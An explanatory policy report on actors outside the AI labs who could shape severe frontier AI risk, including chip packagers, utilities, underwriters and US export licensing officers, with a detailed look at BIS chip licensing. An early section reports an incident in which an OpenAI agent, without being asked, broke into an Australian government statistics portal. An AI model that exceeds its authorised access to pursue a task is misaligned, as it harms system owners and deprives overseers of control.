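# Powerful but inattentive actors who could shape frontier AI risk

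## Where frontier AI developers depend on outsiders

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. This takes an enormous amount of computing, and the developers make little of what that computing requires. They buy or rent chips, draw on other people's electricity grids, and need permits, insurance and customers like any large business. Many decisions about frontier AI therefore fall to people whose work is not AI safety, such as export licensing officers, compliance staff at cloud companies, managers of chip packaging plants, grid planners, underwriters and government buyers.

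The definition of "frontier" AI is partly a matter of convention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term loosely, for "particularly capable general-purpose AI". California's legislators needed a definition that a company could check, so they based theirs on the amount of computing used. Their 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts a model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

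### What counts as a severe risk

Severe risk means harm on the scale of mass casualties, lasting loss of human control, or attacks on critical systems such as power grids. It excludes ordinary product harms, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent or a hiring tool marking down older applicants. Those harms can be serious, but they are a separate problem that different people work on.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Severe risk includes the worst cases of malicious use, such as help with a biological weapon, and the worst malfunction, loss of control. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Most of the risks they class as systemic, such as disruption of the labour market, do not count as severe risk.

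California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" more exactly. The term covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a slow loss of control in which no one event exceeded either threshold would not qualify, though it would be a severe risk in the sense above.

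A 2026 incident in Australia somewhat resembled a severe AI risk but was nearly harmless. OpenAI's research team had assigned one of the company's agents, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to research public spending on medicines. According to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), the agent tried different techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal, including non-public files. Nobody had asked it to break in. The portal held aggregate health data, and investigators found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. Coker dates the incident to June, while the Associated Press story published by ABC News as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to July 18.

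OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing misaligned model activity, and told the Australian government on September 10 in an email to a general mailbox. The report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later. Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach. The incident, in which the developer's agent got past a barrier without being told to, fell far below the thresholds in SB 53.

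### From the packaging line to the government customer

The dependence is easiest to see by following one accelerator, the specialised kind of chip on which developers train and run their models.

A company such as Nvidia designs the processor and a foundry makes it, but it is not much use for frontier AI until a packaging firm joins it to stacks of fast memory. Only a few firms, above all TSMC in Taiwan, can do this step, called advanced packaging, at the quality and volume the leading chips need. The packaging firm decides whose chips get a place on its lines, and it can turn down an order or leave it waiting.

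US rules require an export licence to send the finished accelerator to some countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to grant the licence, and it can attach conditions or take a long time to decide. An accelerator that stays in the United States doesn't need an export licence.

Next the accelerator goes into a data centre with thousands of others. The data centre needed a permit from a local planning body, which could have refused it or limited the site's size, noise or water use.

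The building also needs power, often as much as a town uses. An electricity utility treats such a customer as a large load, which needs its own grid study and connection terms. The utility can make the customer wait for a connection, charge it for new equipment, or require it to accept curtailment, a cut in its electricity use when the grid is short of power.

Many developers rent their computing, so a cloud company may well own the accelerators they use. Its compliance staff carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and how it will use the service. They can refuse a customer or suspend it later.

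When a developer sells access to a trained model, business customers often expect the developer to carry liability insurance. An underwriter can refuse coverage, charge more for it, or add an AI exclusion, which removes losses caused by AI from the policy.

The last outsider is a government department that wants to use the model. Its procurement office can decline to buy it or make the purchase conditional on tests, security measures or limits on use.

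Each of these people decides about a production slot, a shipment or an insurance policy, not about whether a model should exist. Some of these decisions affect a developer more than others, because it can train a model without an insurance policy or a government contract but not without chips and electricity.

### Leverage, inattention and engagement

Leverage is an actor's ability to stop, delay, set the price of or impose conditions on something a frontier developer needs. Mendelow (1981), in *Environmental Scanning*, a paper on how organisations should watch the outside parties they depend on, traced such power to four sources: possession of a resource, control over the alternatives, authority, and influence over others who hold power. A packaging firm's leverage comes from a scarce resource and a licensing office's from authority. Mendelow also noted that a sole supplier loses its power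 once a substitute appears, so an organisation's leverage depends on its situation. A developer has a workaround if it can find another supplier, place, technology or legal route, and an actor that refuses such a developer may achieve little beyond losing the developer's business.

Inattention here means making decisions that affect frontier AI without weighing its severe risks. An organization can follow AI closely, as nearly every large utility and insurer probably did by 2026, and still be inattentive in this sense.

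An organisation can attend to AI at different levels. One is AI as business, as when a utility forecasts how much electricity data centres will use or a chip-packaging firm decides whether to build another plant. A second is AI's ordinary harms, as when an underwriter worries about claims over a chatbot's false statements or a procurement office asks about privacy and bias. A third, less common level is severe risk. An organisation attending to it would ask whether the model that its chips, power or policy makes possible could help somebody build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, and would let the answer affect its decision. Thorough attention at one level doesn't guarantee any at the next. For example, an insurer could employ a whole team on AI claims without anyone on it having considered loss of control.

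National security attention is hard to classify in this scheme. An export officer who fears that a foreign army will use a chip is thinking about grave harm, and some of that harm, such as cyberattacks, is a severe risk by any definition. But the officer is concerned with who will hold the chip, and loss of control could begin with a model run by a friendly actor.

The best evidence of an actor's attention is what it based a decision on, such as a question on an application form, a condition in a licence, a clause in a policy, or an official's stated reason for a refusal. A public statement about responsible AI is much weaker evidence.

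Engagement means briefing, advising, lobbying, funding or legally obliging an actor so that it takes severe risk into account. In 2024, California's legislators tried to impose legal obligations through SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required operators of computer clusters to run "know your customer" checks and to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no such duties for cluster operators and places its safety duties on developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

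Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, but they note that researchers have discussed public procurement and insurance markets as ways for governments to encourage investment in society's resilience to AI. They found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work for AI.

### Power without interest

The power-interest grid is a standard tool managers use to spot people who could matter to a project but are not thinking about it. It sorts stakeholders, meaning those who can affect the project or have something at stake in it, by their power over it and their interest in it. Teachers of management usually credit the grid to Mendelow; the Open University's free course *Successful IT systems* cites a 1991 work. Mendelow's 1981 paper has a different grid, which plots power against how fast the stakeholder's circumstances are changing. In that paper, Mendelow also suggested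 rating each source of power from 1 to 5 and counting a stakeholder as powerful if its score was above the average for all stakeholders. On a grid scored this way, "high power" means more power than the average stakeholder has, which may not be enough to stop anything.

In its version of the power-interest grid, the University of Birmingham advises its managers to engage closely with stakeholders who have both power and interest, keep those with interest but little power informed, spend little effort on those with neither, and "keep satisfied" those with power but little interest. A textbook chapter, Cleveland State University's *Stakeholder Management*, gives government and regulatory agencies as the example of this last group, and warns that they may use their power in unwanted ways if dissatisfied.

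This advice is meant for the person running the project. A developer that followed it would keep the utility and the licensing office content and would have no reason to make them more interested. Someone worried about severe risk wants nearly the opposite, which is for actors that already have power to take more interest. An actor's position on the grid also depends on the subject. An insurer with a busy AI practice has high interest in AI claims but may have almost none in severe risk. Positions also change over time. The Open University's course advises managers to keep checking for shifts in interest, and calls power "a much more slippery concept", since groups with little of it separately can have a surprising amount together.

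Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed a finer way to classify stakeholders in 1997. According to a summary by the Government of South Australia, it uses three attributes: power, legitimacy (others see the stakeholder's actions as proper) and urgency (the stakeholder's claim calls for immediate action). The possible combinations give seven classes. A dormant stakeholder has power but not legitimacy or urgency, so its power goes unused.

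"Dormant" suits the outsiders in the chain when the issue is severe AI risk, but not in their own fields. A utility or a licensing office has legitimacy in its field, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood call an actor with power and legitimacy but no urgent claim "dominant". Yet legitimacy depends on the purpose. A utility may properly delay a connection that would overload the local grid, but if it delayed one because its engineers feared the model, its regulator and its customer would both question its right to do so. On severe risk, the utility therefore has power but little legitimacy or urgency, which makes it close to dormant. A briefing may make the utility's claim urgent, but would not by itself make it legitimate, and the scheme classes a stakeholder with power and urgency but no legitimacy as "dangerous".

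### Why these actors and not others

Chip designers, AI companies and legislatures have at least as much power over frontier AI as anyone in the chain, but they are hard to call inattentive. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to put AI firms under a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington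 block unsafe models*, 2026). Chip designers depend on demand for AI and lobby over the export rules.

All of them may still give severe risk too little weight. But they have had years of public argument to consider, so another briefing is unlikely to help them, though it might help a grid planner or an underwriter.

Engaging an outside actor helps only if the actor has real leverage over the developer and the engagement reduces risk. An office with the formal power to refuse may still lack usable leverage, for example because it has a legal duty to approve, a superior can overrule it, or a competitor would take the business. An actor with leverage may listen and change nothing, or add paperwork that nobody reads. Even if it takes the warning seriously and refuses, the developer may go to a less cautious supplier and train the same model a few months later.

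## Theory: when power over a supply or a permission can reduce risk

The case for engaging inattentive actors has four premises:

1. The actor has leverage over frontier developers.
2. It does not now use that leverage to reduce severe risk.
3. Engagement would change its conduct.
4. The changed conduct would lower severe risk.

The argument needs all four premises, so someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put only about 24% on the conclusion (0.7 to the fourth power). Mistakenly briefing an actor that has no leverage, or that already uses it well, wastes some time, but briefing one that then raises risk does harm.

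Scholars of law, international relations and organisations have studied parts of this problem, mostly with banks, accountants and public services in mind. Some of their work applies only loosely to frontier AI.

### Physical inputs as points of control

Much of the argument that outsiders have leverage comes from work on compute governance, the governing of AI through the computing power it needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few firms dominate the supply.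 In early 2024 TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

Later papers use the same facts more ambitiously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could track the supply of AI chips by monitoring fewer than 20 fabrication plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes also monitoring memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares making AI chips to enriching uranium, and says export controls have helped keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. But that comparison concerns keeping chips from rogue actors, which is a different task from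 restraining a rich, lawful customer whose business the suppliers want.

A concentrated market doesn't give anyone leverage by itself. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use the hubs of global networks, the few points through which most of the traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can watch what goes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States also used the internet to collect information on a huge scale, but it had no domestic institutions that could make its companies cut other countries off. Because the European Union's financial regulation was fragmented, it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. The oil market has so many sellers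 that there is no single point to control.

Advanced packaging looks like one of these hubs. Electricity is more like oil, because even if a utility is the only supplier in its area, a developer can often build elsewhere. Under the theory, the state with authority over the hub holds the power, and the firm that runs the hub has it only indirectly. A packaging plant's government might therefore be a better audience than its managers.

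Leverage also weakens with use. Farrell and Newman think the US decision to cut the Chinese firm ZTE out of global supply chains led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that countries could eventually end today's opportunity for control by making their own chips, and *An International Agreement* acknowledges that China already makes some notable ones. Sastry and colleagues note that each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

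*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, which is that the main policies for controlling AI through hardware assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. Overall, the compute papers make a good case that somebody could interrupt the supply of frontier computing at a few places, but they give much less reason to think that an underwriter or a procurement officer could do so.

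### When a gatekeeper works

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual example is an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Huang, whose University of Chicago dissertation extends Kraakman's theory, gives two reasons for holding gatekeepers liable: some wrongdoers could never pay for the harm they do, so a larger fine won't deter them, and a third party may catch them earlier and at less cost than the police.

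*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. The misconduct must be serious and something that practicable penalties cannot deter. The gatekeeper's own incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's alternatives in the market. And legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

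Severe AI risk arguably meets the condition about penalties, since no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe with mass casualties. It probably meets the condition about incentives too, because suppliers earn money from what they supply.

Reliable control is harder to achieve. File sharing, Zittrain's own subject, shows how control can fail when the market offers alternatives. Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of similar software. Newer file-sharing networks often had no central service to shut down.

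Detection may be even harder. A utility can see how many megawatts a building draws but not whether the computers inside are training a frontier model or streaming films. Even perfect knowledge of the computing wouldn't be enough to identify every risk. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that computing power is a practical bottleneck for frontier research but denies that it is a good proxy for the risk that someone will turn a model into a weapon. Sastry and colleagues likewise list specialised models that need little computing power among the limits of their approach.

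A larger mismatch is that Kraakman's gatekeepers refuse to help with misconduct that somebody else has already defined, whereas training a frontier model is legal. Unlike an accountant who refuses a client, a utility that refuses a developer because of severe risk usually cannot cite a rule that the developer has broken. Gatekeeper theory therefore most strongly supports engagement where a legislature has first prohibited something, or at least required something that a third party could check.

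Outright refusal is also only one of the roles Kraakman described. A bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports what it finds. A utility could hardly be more than a crude bouncer. A cloud company or an insurer might manage to be a chaperone to a long-standing customer. Almost any of these actors could report, so an organisation that could never stop a project might still tell a government that the project exists. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "visibility" and treat it as a benefit separate from enforcement.

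Having more gatekeepers along the chain does not necessarily reduce risk. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on the lawyers, auditors and others who take part in business deals, argues that each one's power to deter fraud depends on the others, and that splitting the work among them leaves gaps in US securities law. The AI chain has the same weakness, because the cloud company may assume that the export office has checked the customer, and the insurer may assume that the cloud company has.

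### Why an alerted actor may not change

An organisation can leave its leverage unused for ordinary reasons, such as inattention. Ocasio (1997) argued in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that a firm's actions depend on what its decision-makers attend to, and that its rules, resources and relationships determine which issues reach which people. The idea goes back to the Carnegie school, the group around the economist Herbert Simon. According to Jonaityte and Warglien's survey *Attention and organizations*, the school saw organisations as a response to the limits of human attention, with hierarchies and job design directing each person to one part of the work. On this view, a grid planner may never think about loss of control over AI because the design of the job directs their attention to other things.

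If that is right, the effect of a single briefing will probably fade. A new question on an application form, with a named person who must read the answer, has a better chance of lasting, but the planner who reads those answers has less time for faults on the grid. A weakness of the theory is its broad definition of strategy, which *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) gives as the pattern of an organisation's attention. Almost any change in conduct can then count as a change in attention, so the theory is better at explaining past neglect than at predicting what a briefing will do.

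It also matters who inside the organisation gets the briefing. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that front-line public workers, such as teachers and police officers, make policy through their discretion in everyday cases. By analogy, a licensing officer who decides which applications need a closer look may matter as much as the regulation. But *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* objects that Lipsky sets aside the discretion of senior managers, which a qualitative study also found to be significant. Someone seeking a change may therefore need to persuade both the licensing officers and the head of the agency, because the head could reverse the officers' decisions and the officers could carry on as before despite the head.

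Self-interest can also keep an actor inattentive. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases about messages that customers had posted on online services. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court saw it as a passive distributor. Prodigy, which screened its customers' posts, lost in 1995 because the court held that a service that edits takes on more responsibility. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, but other actors could still face the same incentive. An underwriter or cloud company that asks about severe risk creates a record of what it knew, so its lawyers may advise it not to ask.

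Imposing liability might not solve this. In Huang's model, a gatekeeper whose duty is to block misconduct takes less care when the state detects fewer wrongdoers, even if the state raises the punishment for those it catches, because an undetected wrongdoer rarely exposes the gatekeeper's failure. Severe AI harms are rare or still hypothetical, so a careless gatekeeper could go unnoticed for a long time. Huang finds that a gatekeeper whose duty is to report misconduct could take either more or less care when the state detects fewer wrongdoers.

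### Power used for other ends

Anyone who alerts an actor to its power cannot control how the actor uses it. A cloud company that trains its own models could cite safety when it turns away a rival. This worry is realistic because organisations in the industry often hold several roles at once, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes. A government that learns how much depends on one packaging plant could use it in a trade dispute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that computing power is prone to such use because states and companies tend to enclose resources that are easy to meter and deny. Farrell and Newman describe a similar history, in which businesses built central networks for efficiency and states then used them for coercion. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that when regulators enlist firms to police other firms, a badly designed scheme creates a large area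 of unaccountable authority.

One reply is that these actors already have the power and several of them know it. Export offices already use theirs in the rivalry between states. People who engage these actors can also ask for something narrow. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators should set the conditions for access to large-scale computing and that cloud companies should only apply them, since a company that decides for itself has a profit motive to grant too much access. They would also exempt small-scale computing and reserve controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

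The reply is stronger for public offices than for private firms, because public offices have written powers and courts can often review their decisions. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues observed that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". Asking such a company in general terms to use its discretion might make that happen sooner. Asking it to run one defined check, or to report one defined fact, seems much less dangerous.

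### Five tests for each actor

Together these theories suggest five questions to ask about any actor in the chain.

1. What can it withhold? It must control something that developers need in order to train, run or sell a model. A hub in Farrell and Newman's sense qualifies, and one seller among many does not.
2. How fast can a developer find a workaround? The answer should be a number of months, with a cost attached if possible.
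3. Can it tell risky projects from harmless ones? An actor that sees only megawatts or floor space will have to treat them all alike.
4. May it lawfully act on safety grounds? Some offices must approve any application that meets fixed criteria, and some companies must serve every customer on equal terms.
5. What does it attend to now, judging by its decisions and not its public statements?

Some of the answers matter more than others. An actor with nothing to withhold has no leverage, however well it understands the risk, though it may still have something to report. A lack of legal authority is less final, because a legislature can grant that authority. Low attention is a reason to engage with an actor, because there is more to change.

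### How long a refusal lasts

The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose an actor imposes a delay *d*, and the developer's quickest workaround takes a time *a*. The effective delay is the smaller of the two:

effective delay = min(*d*, *a*)

A utility might tell a developer to wait 24 months for a grid connection. If the developer can set up private generation in 8 months, the effective delay is 8 months. If private generation would take 30 months, the developer waits 24. In the 8-month case, lengthening the grid queue would not add to the delay, but anything that slowed the setup of private generation would.

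This is the delay to the power supply, and the delay to the model can be shorter. A developer that began work on private generation 3 months before it heard from the utility loses only 5 months. If the accelerators for the site won't arrive for 6 months anyway, an 8-month wait for power sets the project back by 2. Delays from different actors can also overlap. A 6-month wait for a permit and an 8-month wait for power that run at the same time delay the project by 8 months, not 14. The formula also leaves out money. If private generation costs more than grid power, the utility has made the project more expensive as well as delaying it.

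Now suppose that the utility's queue holds ten projects of equal size, that each loses 8 months, and that only one carries severe risk. The queue causes 80 project-months of delay, 72 of them to harmless work such as hospital records and weather forecasting. If the utility could sort the projects well enough to hold back only the risky one and, by mistake, one harmless one, the total would fall to 16 project-months. The risky project would still lose 8 months, so the whole gain from better sorting is the reduced delay to harmless projects. That affects how long the policy can last, because nine customers with a legitimate grievance will complain to the regulator.

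### What the delay is for

Delaying a model lowers severe risk only if something protective happens during the delay that would not have happened otherwise. The developer might finish a safety test it would have skipped, a government might hire people who can evaluate the model, or software companies might fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. If everyone spends the 8 months as they would have anyway, the same risk probably arrives 8 months later. The risk could even be somewhat larger, because algorithms improve during the wait and may let the developer train a more capable model on the same chips.

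Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to slow AI development deliberately. One is a quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year, which might let safety research "catch up". It would also raise prices, discourage investment in chip plants and give the government little control over who gets the chips. The other is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments buy most or all of the leading chips and release them gradually. Every six months, the reserve might review orders, fill only half of each, and name the safety measures that developers and governments should have in place before the next release. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a reserve would be expensive and might give its managers too much power, and they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable. But a reserve would tie the end of the delay to progress on safety,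 whereas a delay caused by a queue for a grid connection ends when the connection is ready, regardless of that progress.

Sastry and colleagues note that when one company or region slows down alone, others may not follow. If the developer waiting for power is more careful than its competitors, an 8-month delay could let a less careful company reach the same capabilities first, which would increase severe risk.

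## Licence records and an exporter survey: export licensing officers

BIS has the clearest power to refuse of all the outsiders in the chain. This power only covers exports, so BIS mostly affects American frontier developers indirectly, by limiting which chips their foreign competitors can get. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

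### The 90-day timetable

An exporter files its application online, and federal regulations set the timetable from there. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists the steps:

1. BIS has nine calendar days for an initial review, after which it may refer the application to other agencies.
2. Those agencies have 30 days to send back a recommendation.
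3. If they disagree, the case goes to a body called the Operating Committee and, if necessary, on to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
4. Within 90 calendar days of receiving the application, BIS must either resolve it or refer it to the president.

The first two steps take up to 39 days, which leaves 51 of the 90 days for any dispute. The 90-day count pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question. In practice, applications aren't approved automatically after day 90, and the exporter has to keep waiting.

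The timetable limits how long officials may take. A separate review policy for each kind of item sets out what they look for. BIS rewrote its policy for advanced AI chips in January 2026.

### Fewer applications, longer waits

In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the heads of the Commerce Department and BIS that BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also wrote that BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% fewer than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023.

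BIS was finishing less work as it slowed down, whereas an office slowed by a heavier workload should be finishing more. BIS may have had fewer officers, or senior officials may have been holding files back, but the averages alone don't show which.

There is little evidence for staff losses, the most obvious explanation. Warren, citing the Government Accountability Office, wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, but BIS is a small part of the department. She asked BIS how many of its own people had left, so she apparently didn't know. She is also a political opponent of the officials she was writing to. The application count comes from BIS's annual report, while her source for the 62 days is a Politico article.

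An average of 62 days is still within the legal limit. Exporters complain mostly about the applications that take far longer.

### What the exporters reported

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026, requesting one reply per company from the head of trade compliance or someone in a similar role. Three trade associations in semiconductors and information technology distributed the questionnaire. Forty-one people started it and 31 gave usable answers. Nearly all of them worked for firms with more than 500 employees, and about two thirds of the firms were in semiconductors.

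More than half of the firms (56%) reported average waits above 180 days, twice the legal limit. Another 22% reported averages within the limit, and a third reported averages of 300 days or more. Firms that named China as a primary market had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others.

These percentages are based on very few firms. The two medians come from 20 firms and 7 firms, and if the same 27 answered the question about average waits, "56%" means 15 companies. As CSIS acknowledges, firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply, the associations' members have a stake in looser licensing, and nobody could check the answers. CSIS also could not separate waits for exports to China from waits for exports to allies, because it asked each firm for one average. A firm with China as a primary market may also sell more sensitive goods.

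Still, the survey and the official average are compatible. The 62-day average covers every kind of controlled export, whereas the survey leans heavily towards semiconductors. If BIS calculates its average from completed applications, an application it has held for a year doesn't affect the average until BIS decides it.

The survey is more useful on where applications get stuck. Several respondents told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. Others complained that BIS took a long time to assign an officer and had too few people who understood semiconductors. Some firms had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where an application stood.

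### How much the officers decide

A good briefing for a few dozen export licensing officers might change a lot if they were approving chip shipments without considering what the chips could be used to train.

It doesn't fit the decisions that matter most for frontier AI. Warren cites press reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, was stalling applications to review large amounts of documents about them. Kessler can't be reading everything, since 30,500 applications a year is about 120 every working day. Officers presumably still decide most routine cases, or do all the work on them. But CSIS recommends giving career staff more authority over "routine or low-risk cases", which suggests that senior officials have been deciding some of those too.

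For AI chips, leaders have sometimes pressed staff to hurry. Kessler pushed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, for China, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Former officials quoted in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* describe "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. These unnamed or former staff may have grievances, but their accounts match what exporters told CSIS about files waiting on the leadership.

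Some important decisions start outside BIS. The agency announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its main chip rule of that year was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Officers still have some smaller powers. They can ask the applicant a question, which pauses the deadline for a decision, or write an assessment that a superior would find awkward to ignore. Lipsky's argument that front-line workers make policy through everyday cases probably holds for machine parts and laboratory equipment. It is much weaker for a licence covering 75,000 AI chips, because such licences are few and senior officials all want a say in them.

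### 879,000 chips approved

The best record of how BIS decides about AI chips became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing information that the law normally protects. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about a quarter of the request, but BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may have been pending or withdrawn.

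The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD received permission to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The approved buyers also included Baidu, DiDi, Kuaishou and the carmaker BYD. The committee noted that the US defence department has designated Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The department designated some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

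BIS's tables, dated May 11, list these transactions as "Approved, not shipped", so they aren't evidence that any of the chips reached China. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s there despite holding some licences.

All of these approvals came from 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated local news report and so a weak source. If the count is right, the average application covered about 42,000 chips, and a single senior official could easily read all 21 files. At the 2025 rate, BIS would have processed about 15,000 applications in the same six months, so about one in 700 mattered to frontier AI.

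Given these records, the delays exporters complained about seem unlikely to reflect caution about AI. While exporters to China were reporting median waits of seven months, BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips that could help train frontier models. A shortage of officers may well have lengthened waits for ordinary licences, but it didn't prevent these approvals.

The policy BIS published in January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shows what it weighed. Until then, BIS had in effect presumed that it would deny applications to send chips like the H200 to China. It now considers them case by case if they meet conditions set out in the Federal Register. The exports must not reduce supply to US customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer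 must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

These conditions concern American supply and who gets to use the chips. They don't require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to plan how to keep control of them. BIS was paying close attention to AI as a matter of business and national rivalry, but it was still inattentive, in the sense used here, to much of the severe risk.

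### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next major step was to tighten its rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, the day of Mast's release, and applies while the agency collects comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

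The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It narrows the ways chip fabricators and packaging firms can show that a chip falls outside the controls, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

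BIS chose the five countries because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up somewhere else. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. A large exclusion covers chips going to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. These chips need no licence under the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American developer could therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with its own chips without a licensing officer's approval, though the requirement would still apply to other companies that want to build there.

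BIS justifies the rule partly by dangers that count as severe risks, warning that a foreign power could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The dangers it lists all come from hostile users, not from loss of control. According to a footnote, an executive order has substituted "Super Intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", so the rule's constant use of the phrase doesn't indicate concern about loss of control.

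The rule will almost certainly add to BIS's workload. Repealing the Diffusion Rule saves no work, because BIS was never processing applications under it. The five countries will bring new applications, and staff will have to read the reports on exempt American shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS may also take up to 90 days to decide, so a data centre that applied on the first day might not hear until the last, even if BIS met its deadline. Most firms in the CSIS survey said BIS was missing that deadline.

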